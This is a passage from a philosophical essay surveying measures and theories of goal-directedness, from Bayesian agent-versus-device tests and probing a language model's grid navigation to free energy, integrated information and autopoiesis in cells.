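| 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | About 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | About 12 to 1 for device |

For the straight route, the unrounded scores are 18.16 and 11.31. They differ by 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 940, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.999. The poor route favours the agent even more strongly, partly because a longer route provides more evidence. The triangle wasted 30 steps, but it reached a balloon that a system reacting only to the cell ahead would have been unlikely to reach.

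The method classified the random movement as a device with a probability of 0.92, but this result is less informative than it looks because Bayes' rule divided all the probability between devices and agents, leaving none for "neither". Giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either family's score.

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards another before reaching it. Agents with a fixed goal predicted this badly, with a score of 92.1 against 64.5 for devices, which makes the odds about a trillion to 1 for a device. A second calculation allowed agents to change goals with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, so changes become less likely over time. The agent score fell to 30.3, and the odds became about 700 trillion to 1 for an agent. The second calculation is more reasonable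 because people do change their minds, but the triangle's movements were the same in both, so the reversal shows how much the result depends on which agents the observer considers.

The choice of devices matters just as much. The device models have no map and use only the last move and the cell ahead, whereas the agent models use best routes the researchers worked out beforehand. A device that stored a whole route might have predicted much better. Orseau and colleagues also describe a more general version that includes every device a computer program could simulate and gives shorter programs more weight. But such a program can contain an interpreter that runs any agent, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the interpreter's fixed length. The evidence for an agent could never exceed that limit, however long we watched. The researchers suggest weakening this effect by also penalising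 programs that take a long time to run.

The thermostat has been described as "on the knife edge" between goal-based and mechanical prediction, because the rule "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". A falling stone is easier to classify, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola, while saying that it wants to reach the ground does not.

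### How well a goal predicts a decision

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores goal-based predictions against chance instead of against a rival mechanism. The score measures how well we can predict a decision by supposing that it optimises a given utility function, which is a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

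A mouse can want cheese and still make mistakes, so they don't assume that it always succeeds. For every rate of success the mouse could have, they find the most random way of behaving that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond the goal and the success rate. They then choose whichever of these predicts the actual mouse best, take the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the mouse does, and subtract the result for pure guessing. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is

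0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function with the sign reversed. The score is zero if the decision cannot affect the utility. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so a system that makes ten two-way choices could score up to 6.9. Comparing the raw scores of a mouse in a corridor and a person crossing a city is therefore misleading.

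The score also falls when a goal is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best routes across a small grid with a cliff along one edge, then enlarged the area that counted as the goal. The best route's score for that goal fell as the area grew, because many other routes would also have succeeded. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the route. The route led to the nearest squares in the goal area, so a narrower goal of just those squares predicted it well.

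On this measure, a thermostat that always switches the heating the right way scores 0.69 for each on-or-off decision, as much as the perfect mouse. A marble gets the same score if we treat rolling left or right as its decision and reaching the bottom of the bowl as its utility. The calculation doesn't require the "decision" to be a choice. Orseau and colleagues could at least find that a mechanical description predicted the marble better, but this measure can't show that because it compares goal-based predictions only with guessing.

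MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, the system must score at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the later one. For example, if the woman's choice of streets affects whether she gets bread only by affecting whether she reaches the shop, her score for reaching the shop will be at least as high as her score for getting bread, even if she has no interest in the shop itself. The choice of outcomes can also make the score trivial. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum score if its "goal" can simply be to respond as it does, which is one reason every system can be described in terms of goals.

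### Changing what an action does

Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal test that separates some of these cases. The test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose an experimenter rearranges the corridor so that going left leads to the cheese on the right. A mouse that was after the cheese should change direction once it has had a chance to learn this. The marble would still roll to the bottom of the bowl even if its arrival there opened a trapdoor beneath it.

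The thermostat also fails the test. If someone connected its switch to an air conditioner instead of a boiler, it would go on cooling a cold room. Its owner would presumably notice and rewire it, so the thermostat and its owner together would pass. We therefore have to say whether a system includes whoever designed or maintains it before we can decide whether it passes.

MacDermott and colleagues note that Kenton's method gives only a yes-or-no answer and requires someone to label in advance which variables describe mechanisms. But they suggest that interventions of this kind may distinguish a true goal from one that predicts behaviour only in familiar conditions. Their own measure cannot make this distinction, and it can give very different scores to two almost identical systems if a single early choice leads them into different surroundings.

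Even a simple system can pass the causal test. We could add a circuit to the thermostat that reverses its switch whenever the room's temperature keeps moving away from the setting. The thermostat would then adapt to the air conditioner, although it would have gained only a second feedback loop. Passing the test is good evidence that an action's effects help control whether the system repeats it, but it doesn't show that the system has any idea of those effects before it acts.

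### From a good prediction to a mind

A high score on any of these measures supports a descriptive goal claim, because it means the goal compactly summarises what the system does. It is not enough to support an intentional goal claim, because the scores are based only on behaviour. Two systems that behave identically get the same score, even if one has a representation of bread and the other has an enormous stored table of responses.

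Orseau and colleagues give a real example of how little a short description of a system's goal may reveal about its internal workings. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that can play at a high level by responding to the current position, without searching through future moves. "It wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of the numbers that make up the network. We would have to examine the network to find out whether it contains anything that represents winning.

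Dennett would reject the demand for a further fact about wanting, since he thinks that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. He has no doubt that behaviour has a pattern, but he treats the claim that a similar pattern in the brain produces it as a plausible hypothesis. He supports this hypothesis by arguing that a system's internal complexity tends to grow explosively as its abilities increase. A stored table for everything a person might do would be impossibly large, so the brain must use some efficient method of representation, and language is the only model we have of such a method.

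This is the best argument for inferring representation from successful prediction, and it gets stronger as the range of behaviour widens. It does not support the claim that a thermostat represents anything, because a thermostat's responses fit in a two-line table. It also does not establish desire, because it concerns how a brain stores and uses information, and something could represent where the bread is without wanting any.

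## Checking whether the goal belongs to the system or to the observer

A goal may predict a system's behaviour because the system has that goal, or because an observer chose the goal to fit the behaviour. Dennett's lectern is an obvious example of the second, since an observer can explain why it stays put by saying that it "wants" to. Recent mathematical work shows that an observer can find a goal to fit the behaviour of almost anything, which raises the suspicion that a person's goals, like the lectern's, belong to the observer.

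### Finding a goal for anything

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a system only by its policy, which gives the probability of each action after any sequence of sensor readings and earlier actions. An observer imagines an environment that receives these actions and returns sensor readings, along with a success signal that the system never sees. A policy is optimal for an environment if no other policy has a higher chance of bringing about success at least once. In that case, whatever the system's real environment, the observer may treat the imagined one as a description of the system's mind, including what it "believes" about its surroundings and what it "wants" from them.

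Every system can be described as acting optimally toward some goal. If success is equally likely whatever the system does, all policies are optimal, including acting at random. That description is trivial, but for any deterministic system, which always acts the same way after the same history, there is also an environment in which its policy is the only optimal one.

In a hypothetical environment that sends the signals "cold" and "warm" at random, a system has a 10% chance of success at each step, as long as it has always switched the heating on after "cold" and off after "warm". If it departs from this pattern even once, it can no longer succeed. A working thermostat is certain to succeed eventually, while a system that copied it for ten steps and then deviated would succeed with a probability of only 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. We could design a similar environment in which a faulty thermostat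 that heats only warm rooms is certain to succeed.

A system that acts at random can't be the only optimal one. Its chance of success is an average over the deterministic policies it mixes, and at least one of those must do as well as the average. McGregor and his co-authors prove that some goal-and-belief description can uniquely specify a system if and only if the system is deterministic.

A stone can only lie still. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), notes that when only one action is possible, there is only one policy and every environment specifies it. We can therefore attribute very different beliefs and goals to the stone, and nothing it does could count against any of them. For example, we could say that it believes it is in a queue at a bakery and wants bread, that it is hiding from an enemy, or that it wants to reach the moon and thinks keeping still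 is the best way to get there.

McGregor and colleagues think this is a problem for anyone trying to tell agents from other systems by their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues did. The problem is less serious if we also ask how economical a description is. The environment I invented for the thermostat contains a complete list of the thermostat's responses, so a description that uses it is no shorter than a description of the mechanism and predicts nothing new. McGregor and colleagues agree that such a description would rarely be useful, and say that their framework has no way yet to rank one description above another.

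The framework also shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose that a system gains nothing from a second success, and that its first move has a 90% chance of succeeding. If the move succeeds, the system enters a room where only action A brings another success. If it fails, the system enters a room where only action B brings success. The system cannot tell the rooms apart, so it should always choose B, which helps if the first move failed and loses nothing if it succeeded. An observer might conclude that the system is sure its first move failed, when the move probably succeeded.

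Even a good description of this kind would not be enough to support an intentional goal claim. McGregor and colleagues point out that someone can believe a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the number of biscuits squared is 49. Their framework treats these as the same belief because both describe the same state of the world. It therefore cannot represent whether a goal depends on how the system thinks of it, which the substitution check is meant to test.

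### Requiring internal states to work as beliefs

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) sets a stricter condition, which applies to the system's internal states. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem of choosing actions without seeing the full state of the world.) The observer must assign each internal state a set of probabilities for some hidden fact. When an input changes the internal state, the new state's probabilities must follow from the old ones by Bayes' rule. Each action must also be the best one for those probabilities, given the rewards the observer attributes to the system.

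Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the machine's confidence that a hidden variable has the value 1 and not 2. Suppose m is 0.5. The machine takes the second of its two actions, after which, in the imagined problem, the variable has the value 1 with probability 0.45. The machine then receives an input that has a probability of 0.9 if the value is 1 and 0.4 if it is 2. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

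(0.45 × 0.9)/(0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.

For this input, the machine's rule replaces m with 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60), which also equals 0.648. If the rule had given 0.7, this interpretation would have failed.

Biehl and Virgo's condition requires a system's beliefs to be consistent, but not true. This is an advantage, because a person can sensibly walk towards a bakery without knowing that it burned down in the night. But the condition is still too easy to meet. For any deterministic machine, we can invent a hidden variable that always changes in step with the machine's internal state, interpret the machine as certain of that variable's value, and add a reward for whatever the machine does in each state. Under this interpretation, its beliefs update perfectly and all its actions are optimal. The condition therefore rules out many particular interpretations, but every deterministic machine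 has at least one that meets it.

### The free energy principle

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, also describes physical systems as if they had beliefs. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, define its statistical free energy in a way that we can write as

F = −ln P(o) + D

where P(o) is the probability that the system's model gives to an observation o. The term −ln P(o) is called surprisal, and it is large when the observation is unlikely. D measures how far the system's beliefs about the cause of the observation are from the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give. Since D is never negative, F is never less than the surprisal.

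Suppose that, in an animal's model, the animal is in the shade 90% of the time and feels hot 90% of the time in the sun and 10% of the time in the shade. The probability of feeling hot is then 0.18, so the surprisal is 1.71. If the animal feels hot but still thinks it is 90% likely to be in the shade, D is 0.37 and F is 2.08. It can reduce F to 1.71 by changing its belief to the correct 50%, or much further by walking into the shade, where it stops feeling hot, because the surprisal of not feeling hot is only 0.20. Perception and action therefore lower the same quantity, and the animal's goal appears in the model as a state the animal expects to be in.

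Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) write in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* that the principle applies to any self-organising system that maintains a steady state away from equilibrium and is statistically separable from its surroundings. This separation requires a boundary, called a Markov blanket, through which all influences between inside and outside must pass. For each state of the boundary, there is a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. An observer can pair the two and call the internal state a belief about the outside.

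This pairing may require very little. When the sun shines on a stone, its surface and interior warm up. The interior's warmth is therefore correlated with sunshine, and we could say that the stone has inferred that the sun is out. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), which defends the free energy principle, accepts that the principle covers stones on some timescales and gives no useful way to separate real cognition from physical processes that merely look cognitive. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and says that it is not a falsifiable theory of how things behave. It compares the principle to that of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball.

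Bruineberg and colleagues object that we should distinguish a scientist who uses a model to make inferences about a system from a system that makes inferences itself. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, questions this distinction by appealing to the view that scientific theories are instruments for prediction. But if the principle is only an instrument, we cannot use it to determine whether the inference, or the goal that goes with it, belongs to the stone or to the scientist.

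The principle gives an observer less freedom than McGregor's framework, because its proponents usually look for a single best set of beliefs, based on the system's actual surroundings. Biehl and Virgo note that in the original versions, a system's model could not differ from the world it lives in. This would make it hard to describe a person with a false belief about a bakery, though some later versions allow for false models.

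### Looking ahead

Beni and Friston accept that the principle applies to a cooling cup of tea, but propose a way to distinguish the tea from the person who drinks it. How fast the tea cools depends only on how much warmer it is now than the room. The drinker may add cold milk because she predicts that the tea will otherwise burn her tongue, or take a small sip first to find out how hot it is. Her model covers the future and the actions she might take, so she can compare actions by scoring each one on how bad she expects its outcome to be, minus the information she expects to gain.

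Beni and Friston call the reach of such a model its temporal depth. They write that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot". They think natural selection has no temporal depth, even though it produces well-adapted organisms, because it works on the variants that exist without modelling what would happen under alternatives.

How far ahead a model predicts is a matter of degree, since one animal may plan for the next ten seconds and another for the winter. But a model either includes the system's own possible actions or it doesn't. If the drinker doesn't add milk because she expects it would make the tea lukewarm, we have to mention the predicted result of something she never did to explain her choice. We don't have to mention any such prediction to explain why tea cools. This would be a difference in kind even if planning evolved gradually.

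It is hard to show that the model is in the system and not just in the observer's description of it. Beni and Friston write that planners "look as if they" weigh up the consequences of their choices, but an observer could say the same of a thermostat, which "expects" that closing its switch will warm the room and that leaving it open will not. They do link planning to a physical condition, which is that a system's actions don't directly affect its internal states, so it has to infer what it is doing. But an electronic thermostat seems to meet this condition too, because its switch affects its sensor only by changing the temperature of the room. Temporal depth would mark a difference in kind if we could show that a system makes predictions and that they guide what it does, but the free energy principle doesn't show this by itself.

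### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples are variations on the mouse that MacDermott and colleagues used to explain their measure:

- If we take away the cheese, no route is better than any other, so a mouse that is searching for cheese looks the same as one that is wandering about.
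- If we replace the mouse with a stone, it cannot move, and again nothing distinguishes the best behaviour from random behaviour.
- If we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every route leads to the same result. Whether the mouse's choices affect the outcome then depends on how we set up the model.

MacDermott's measure gives a score of zero when a decision cannot affect the outcome, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may handle the case of the stone. But a hungry mouse in an empty corridor also scores zero, even though it may want cheese as much as ever. An experimenter can distinguish the two by putting the cheese back, since the mouse will go to it and the stone won't. This suggests that there is still something to measure, but that the measure needs to cover a wider range of situations.

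Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it or just relief from hunger. We could test some of these possibilities by offering cream cheese or delaying the meal, but we can always add another detail to the goal. They also imagine two mice. If one moves away from the cheese, the other cannot tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

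The difficulty of the calculations is a fact about our methods, and Rajcic and Søgaard say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent. The lack of a precise goal is also a weaker objection than it seems. There may be no fact about whether a person on her way to a bakery wants bread in general or a loaf from that shop, because she may not have considered the question. It is still true that she wants bread and not a haircut.

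### Looking for goals inside networks

Researchers can also search for the goal inside the system. In artificial neural networks, they do this with probes, small programs that learn to predict some fact, such as the position of a target, from the numbers inside the network. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems, or different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. They also object that a goal may depend partly on the outside world. A mouse may be looking for cheese while its brain represents only something yellow, and an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus whether or not she knows it.

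To test the first objection, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used probes to try to identify each network's task from its weights. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not encode goals directly, although they allow that the type of probe might be responsible for the result. The inference seems too strong. Many different sets of weights can perform the same task, and researchers more often probe a network's activity while it is working. Sorting points into two groups is also a poor example of pursuing a goal.

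Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probed a model's internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, grids in text form, from 7 to 15 squares wide, and asked it to find its way to a goal square. From the model's activity before it began to reason, a probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. Even in the largest grids, its estimates of the model's position and the goal's position were within two squares of the truth on average. Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves. Using activity from after the model had reasoned, it got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but it rarely got five moves in a row right.

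The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. The model chose one of these moves 82.5% of the time, and 58% of its mistakes would have been correct if the decoded map had been accurate. This is some evidence that the model acts on an imperfect map of the grid. But two of the four moves often lead closer to a goal, so some of this agreement would occur by chance. The best moves on the real grid also matched the model's choices slightly more often, about 87% of the time.

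A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had worked had no effect. The researchers therefore leave open whether the decoded map causes the behaviour.

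Even if the model represents where the goal square is, that would not show that it wants to get there. The prompt told it to go there. In one set of grids, the researchers added a useless key, and the model picked it up in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who assumed that the model's only goal was the one in its instructions would have missed its tendency to go for the key.

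### What the observer cannot choose

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a measure of goal-directedness measures how well a system fits a particular model, but this doesn't make the result subjective. Once an observer has chosen a possible goal and a way to score it, the score depends on the system. Similarly, the measured length of a coastline depends on the ruler, because a shorter ruler follows more of the small bays, but Norway's coast is longer than Belgium's by any sensible ruler.

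*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a system keeps itself or its surroundings within an acceptable range, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings that it updates consistently. The observer has to choose where the system ends, as Samengo also found, and what the system is trying to do and how. Even though every system has some interpretation, the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system's behaviour.

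The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can attribute only one belief to it. A thermostat that is just a two-position switch can have at most two. A detective questioning witnesses and ruling out suspects goes through a long series of beliefs, each dependent on what the detective has just learned. Virgo and colleagues place many other systems between the doorstop and the detective, according to how closely a system's internal states and its surroundings affect each other. They do not yet have a measure of this, but the difference would be one of degree and would not depend on an observer's taste.

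I think the best reply to the claim that goals are only in the eye of the beholder is that some systems restrict which goals we can ascribe to them. We have the most freedom with a stone, because nothing it does can contradict the goal we ascribe to it. A person on her way to buy bread restricts us much more. If we say that she wants a haircut, we will wrongly predict which door she opens and what she does when she hears that the bakery has shut. We could still invent an environment that rewards her for doing exactly what she does, but only after finding out what she would do in every situation.

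### Two brains with the same behaviour

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) argues that the goals we see in a system may belong to us rather than to the system, even when its behaviour is perfect. Animats are simulated creatures. The ones in this study had two sensors, two motors and up to four other elements, each of which could be on or off. Blocks fell towards them one at a time, and they had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Fifty separate populations evolved for 60,000 generations, with the more successful animats leaving more offspring. Thirteen populations produced animats that never made a mistake.

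Anyone watching these animats would say they were trying to catch the small blocks, but their brains differed. In seven of the thirteen, signals passed in one direction only, from the sensors to the motors. In the other six, some elements also fed signals back to one another.

Albantakis interprets this difference using integrated information theory, whose measure, Φ, is how far the parts of a system constrain one another. Φ is zero if we can divide the system so that one part is unaffected by the rest, as we can in any one-way network. On this theory, a one-way brain is a series of switches that an observer has grouped together. It is not a single thing from its own point of view, so a goal cannot belong to it. Albantakis also thinks that decoding information from a brain cannot show whether a goal belongs to the brain or to the observer, because the experimenter chooses what to decode and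 the information may make no difference to the brain.

Having Φ above zero isn't enough for a goal either. The integrated part of one of the perfect brains had just two elements, and Albantakis says that such animats are still a long way from having goals of their own. When tasks were harder and required more memory, evolution tended to produce more integrated brains, probably because integrated brains need fewer elements to do the same task. A one-way network could in principle do any of these tasks with enough elements and time.

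The argument assumes that a system needs feedback between its parts to have a point of view, and the experiment doesn't test this. Both types of brain caught every small block and avoided every large one, and logic gates and past selection explain the behaviour of both. The difference in Φ is therefore not a difference in kind when it comes to explaining behaviour. It might matter for whether an animat experiences anything, but a perfect score at catching blocks isn't evidence of experience.

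## Asking whether success matters to the system itself

Some philosophers and biologists think a goal is a system's own only if the system would cease to exist without its own activity, because only then does success make any difference to it. A bacterium that stops finding food starves, but an animat that misses a block keeps running, because the computer runs it whatever its score. This view would also explain why a plant has interests and a whirlpool does not, a question Bedau left open.

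Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that an organism has purposes because its activity helps determine the conditions of its own existence, a property called self-maintenance. A candle flame also seems to keep itself going, so a defender of the view has to say what kind of self-maintenance counts.

### How a cell makes itself

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making, in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually produces the parts that carry out those processes, along with a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Their standard example was a living cell.

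A cell's metabolism is the network of reactions that extracts energy from food and builds new molecules, including the fats and proteins of the cell's membrane. The membrane keeps the reacting molecules together and controls what enters and leaves. If it burst, the molecules would drift apart and metabolism would stop. Without metabolism, the membrane would decay and not be replaced. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adds that a new protein works only after it has folded into the right shape, and that it folds properly only in the right chemical surroundings. Membrane proteins, which also had to fold, maintain those surroundings by moving substances in and out of the cell.

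Later theorists describe this circle in terms of constraints. A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being used up by it. The cylinder of a car engine, for example, makes expanding gas push a piston instead of spreading in all directions. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition in the Evolving Universe?* (2024) points out that cells, unlike cars, build their own constraints. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up, because the reaction leaves it unchanged. The enzyme eventually breaks down, and the cell has to make another. Montévil and Mossio (2015) call this arrangement closure of constraints, meaning that each constraint in the set depends on others in the set and helps to maintain others. The cell is otherwise open, since it needs food and has to get rid of heat and waste.

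This account of biological function does not depend on history. The heart's function is to pump blood because the body's organs, including the heart itself, now depend on that pumping. If a chemist assembled a working bacterium, its parts would have functions immediately, even though natural selection had never acted on them.

### Flames, beads and bacteria

A thermostat fails the test because someone else chose its setting, and it will last just as long whether or not the room reaches 20 °C. A thermostat whose casing would crack in a frost would help to preserve itself by heating the room, but it still would not make or replace its sensor or its switch.

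A candle flame is a harder case because it produces some of the conditions it needs. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapour and burns, while the rising hot gas draws in fresh air. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) describes candles, tornadoes and convection cells as closing a loop of processes but not necessarily a loop of constraints. The wick is one constraint that the flame needs but does not make.

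A flame and a bacterium both depend on fuel they didn't make, wax for the flame and sugar for the bacterium, so this dependence can't distinguish them. The distinction has to rest on the structures that channel the fuel. A wick's job is more like that of an enzyme or a membrane than that of fuel, and the flame doesn't make its wick, while the bacterium makes its own enzymes and membrane.

The same distinction applies to the bead tree. The voltage supplies its energy, and the experimenters provided the structures around it: the beads, the dish and the metal ring. The tree produces only one constraint, its own shape, which carries the current that holds it together. *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) separates variables that only affect the tree, such as the voltage, from variables that the tree also affects, such as the charge on the oil. It leaves open whether the tree is an individual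 in its own right. If not, the tree's survival is just a fortunate result of how the experimenters set up the dish.

A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets the criterion, although it steers very simply. Antikythera's *Survival*, part of an online book on intelligence, describes the method, which the biophysicist Howard Berg and colleagues studied in the 1970s. The bacterium cannot tell left from right. It can only swim forwards or tumble, which points it in a random new direction, and it tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising. If it swims at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last an average of 1.5 seconds when sugar is rising and 1 second when sugar is falling, an average run covers 30 micrometres up the gradient or 20 down it. If it sets off each way equally often, it gains 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds of swimming, or 4 micrometres per second.

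The sugar a bacterium swims toward feeds the metabolism that rebuilds its membrane and the filaments it swims with, so swimming helps maintain the parts that make swimming possible. Barandiaran and Egbert (2014) note in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* that we can describe a bacterium as failing to climb a gradient, but it makes little sense to say that a planet has failed to follow its orbit.

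But an organism can have a need that plays no part in guiding what it does. People need to avoid strong radiation, yet they cannot feel it. *The Challenge of Normativity* uses this example to distinguish a standard that applies to an organism from one that the organism responds to. Similarly, a bacterium might swim towards sugar because of a mechanism unconnected to its metabolism. Barandiaran and Egbert accept that in their model, the processes that determine whether the organism survives are separate from those that steer it. They think the organism follows its own standard only if the survival processes have some effect on the steering ones. An experimenter could look for such an effect by checking whether well-fed bacteria respond less to sugar than hungry ones.

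### Deacon's sharp transition

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon and his supporters think that a circle of mutual production is not enough. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, considers three molecules: A speeds up the production of B, B of C, and C of A. Together they produce more of themselves, and they would count as autopoietic if they had a boundary. Yet it is hard to say what benefits. The original A gains nothing, because each new A is a different molecule, and the better the circle works, the sooner it runs out of raw materials.

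Deacon's solution is a simple chemical system called an autogen, in which two processes limit each other. One is a circle of catalysts like A, B and C. The other is the self-assembly of a shell, like the protein coat of a virus. The catalysts produce the shell's building blocks as a by-product, so a shell tends to form where the reactions are fastest and to trap the catalysts inside. The shell keeps the catalysts from drifting apart and stops the reactions before they use up the raw materials around them. If something breaks the shell where raw materials are plentiful, the reactions start again and build one or more new shells.

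García-Valdecasas calls this step a "radical phase transition". Whirlpools, tornadoes and flames don't reach it because they deplete whatever sustains them. An autogen does, because its two processes together preserve a whole that benefits from what they do. García-Valdecasas relies on the principle of maximum entropy production, which is doubtful as a general law, but the argument doesn't need it, because any set of catalysts with free access to a limited stock of raw materials will eventually use them up.

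A more serious problem is how little an autogen can do. *The Challenge of Normativity* objects that an autogen can rebuild itself but does not seem to distinguish better conditions from worse ones, whereas the bead tree at least moves. Autogens have a structure that preserves them because chemical systems without one fell apart. That would explain why autogens became common, but not why lasting is good for an autogen.

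### Goals in sensing and moving

Any account of goals has to allow for failure. If a system's goal were whatever state it settles into, no system could fail to reach its goal. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, add that the ultimate goal of every living thing would then be to die. Heylighen's definition avoids making death a goal, because a dead body is on its way to equilibrium, but it may still imply that no system can fail.

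Barandiaran and Rama locate goals in how an animal organises its sensing and movement. A habit maintains itself because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles involved, which makes the next one easier. Barandiaran and Rama compare a single habit to a parasite. A web of interdependent habits forms an identity, which, like a body, needs certain conditions to continue. Within that web, small goals serve larger ones. For example, someone at a party who wants ginger ale looks in the fridge, then goes to a shop and then a café, because the drink also helps them feel at ease with other people.

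On this account, behaviour is goal-directed only if it starts because of the goal, adjusts to obstacles on the way, and ends differently depending on whether it succeeds. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note in the street bends down in order to pick it up, but she did not walk there in order to find it. After a failure, the system must adjust its method, try another method or turn to a different goal. A washing machine that keeps repeating one program does none of these, and neither does a thermostat with a broken boiler.

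Barandiaran and Rama's main example is an error that the psychologist Jean Piaget found in infants aged 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds, the adult hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. If the infant then has to wait a few seconds, it often searches at A again. In related experiments, infants changed course when someone moved the box they were heading for, and they looked at other people more after searching in the wrong place. Infants also do better at B if they search standing up instead of sitting. Barandiaran and Rama explain the error as a conflict between a habit of moving towards A and the goal of getting the toy.

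This is good evidence that a goal is not just the place where behaviour ends up. But the account depends heavily on what infants do immediately after they fail, and Barandiaran and Rama found little published research on that. Experimenters told them that some infants go straight on to B. The error also provides no evidence about self-maintenance, because a robot with a strong habit and a weak memory could make the same mistake, and Barandiaran and Rama would still say its goals came from its designer.

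### Why self-maintenance may not be enough

*A Matter of Time* treats closure as the basis of agency but distinguishes four conditions. A system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints. It is goal-directed if it tends to keep itself within conditions it can survive. It is an agent only if its own organisation also lets it change how it deals with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. The fourth condition, open-endedness, is a system's ability to change what it measures, what it can do and what counts as success. These conditions are not successive stages of evolution. A virus, for example, cannot regenerate its own constraints, but it takes part in agent-like processes inside a host.

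The article finds a primitive form of anticipation in closure itself, because a cell's parts decay at different rates and the cell has to replace each one before it fails. This seems too generous, since a cell that constantly makes an enzyme will have a replacement ready without predicting anything. A bacterium that swims towards food before it runs short is a better example, though natural selection could have produced its rule for tumbling without giving it any representation of the future. Jaeger accepts this and says that an organism's "predictive models" need not be representations.

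Jaeger uses closure to argue that machines have no goals of their own. Engineers keep a computer's program separate from its hardware, and running the program does not build the processor. In a cell, DNA specifies the proteins that read DNA, and those proteins work only if the whole cell maintains the conditions in which they fold. A computer could simulate this circular dependence, but a simulated membrane would not hold the computer together. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm's goals always come from outside it, even when it controls a robot.

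The contrast between cells and present-day computers is sound, but the origin of a goal can't disqualify machines. Natural selection gave the bacterium its rule for tumbling, and Jaeger still counts the bacterium's goals as its own. On this view, the test is whether the machine's existence depends on what it does. *A Matter of Time* allows that a synthetic system could be an agent if it regenerated its own constraints and anticipated as a cell does. Jaeger also thinks that algorithms are very unlikely to achieve general intelligence, but that is a separate claim, because a system can solve a problem even if its existence doesn't depend on solving it.

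### Whether survival creates a standard

Maturana and Varela originally called organisms "purposeless" machines and held that talk of aims belongs to an observer's description. In a 2002 article with Andreas Weber, however, Varela attributed "intrinsic teleology" to organisms. He reversed his position while keeping much the same picture of the cell, which suggests that the picture alone does not settle whether organisms have purposes.

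Froese, Karelin and Ikegami raise a related objection in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*. If a cell's constraints already explain everything it does, its goals add nothing to the explanation. We would expect a bacterium to move the same way whether or not we assumed that reaching sugar was good for it.

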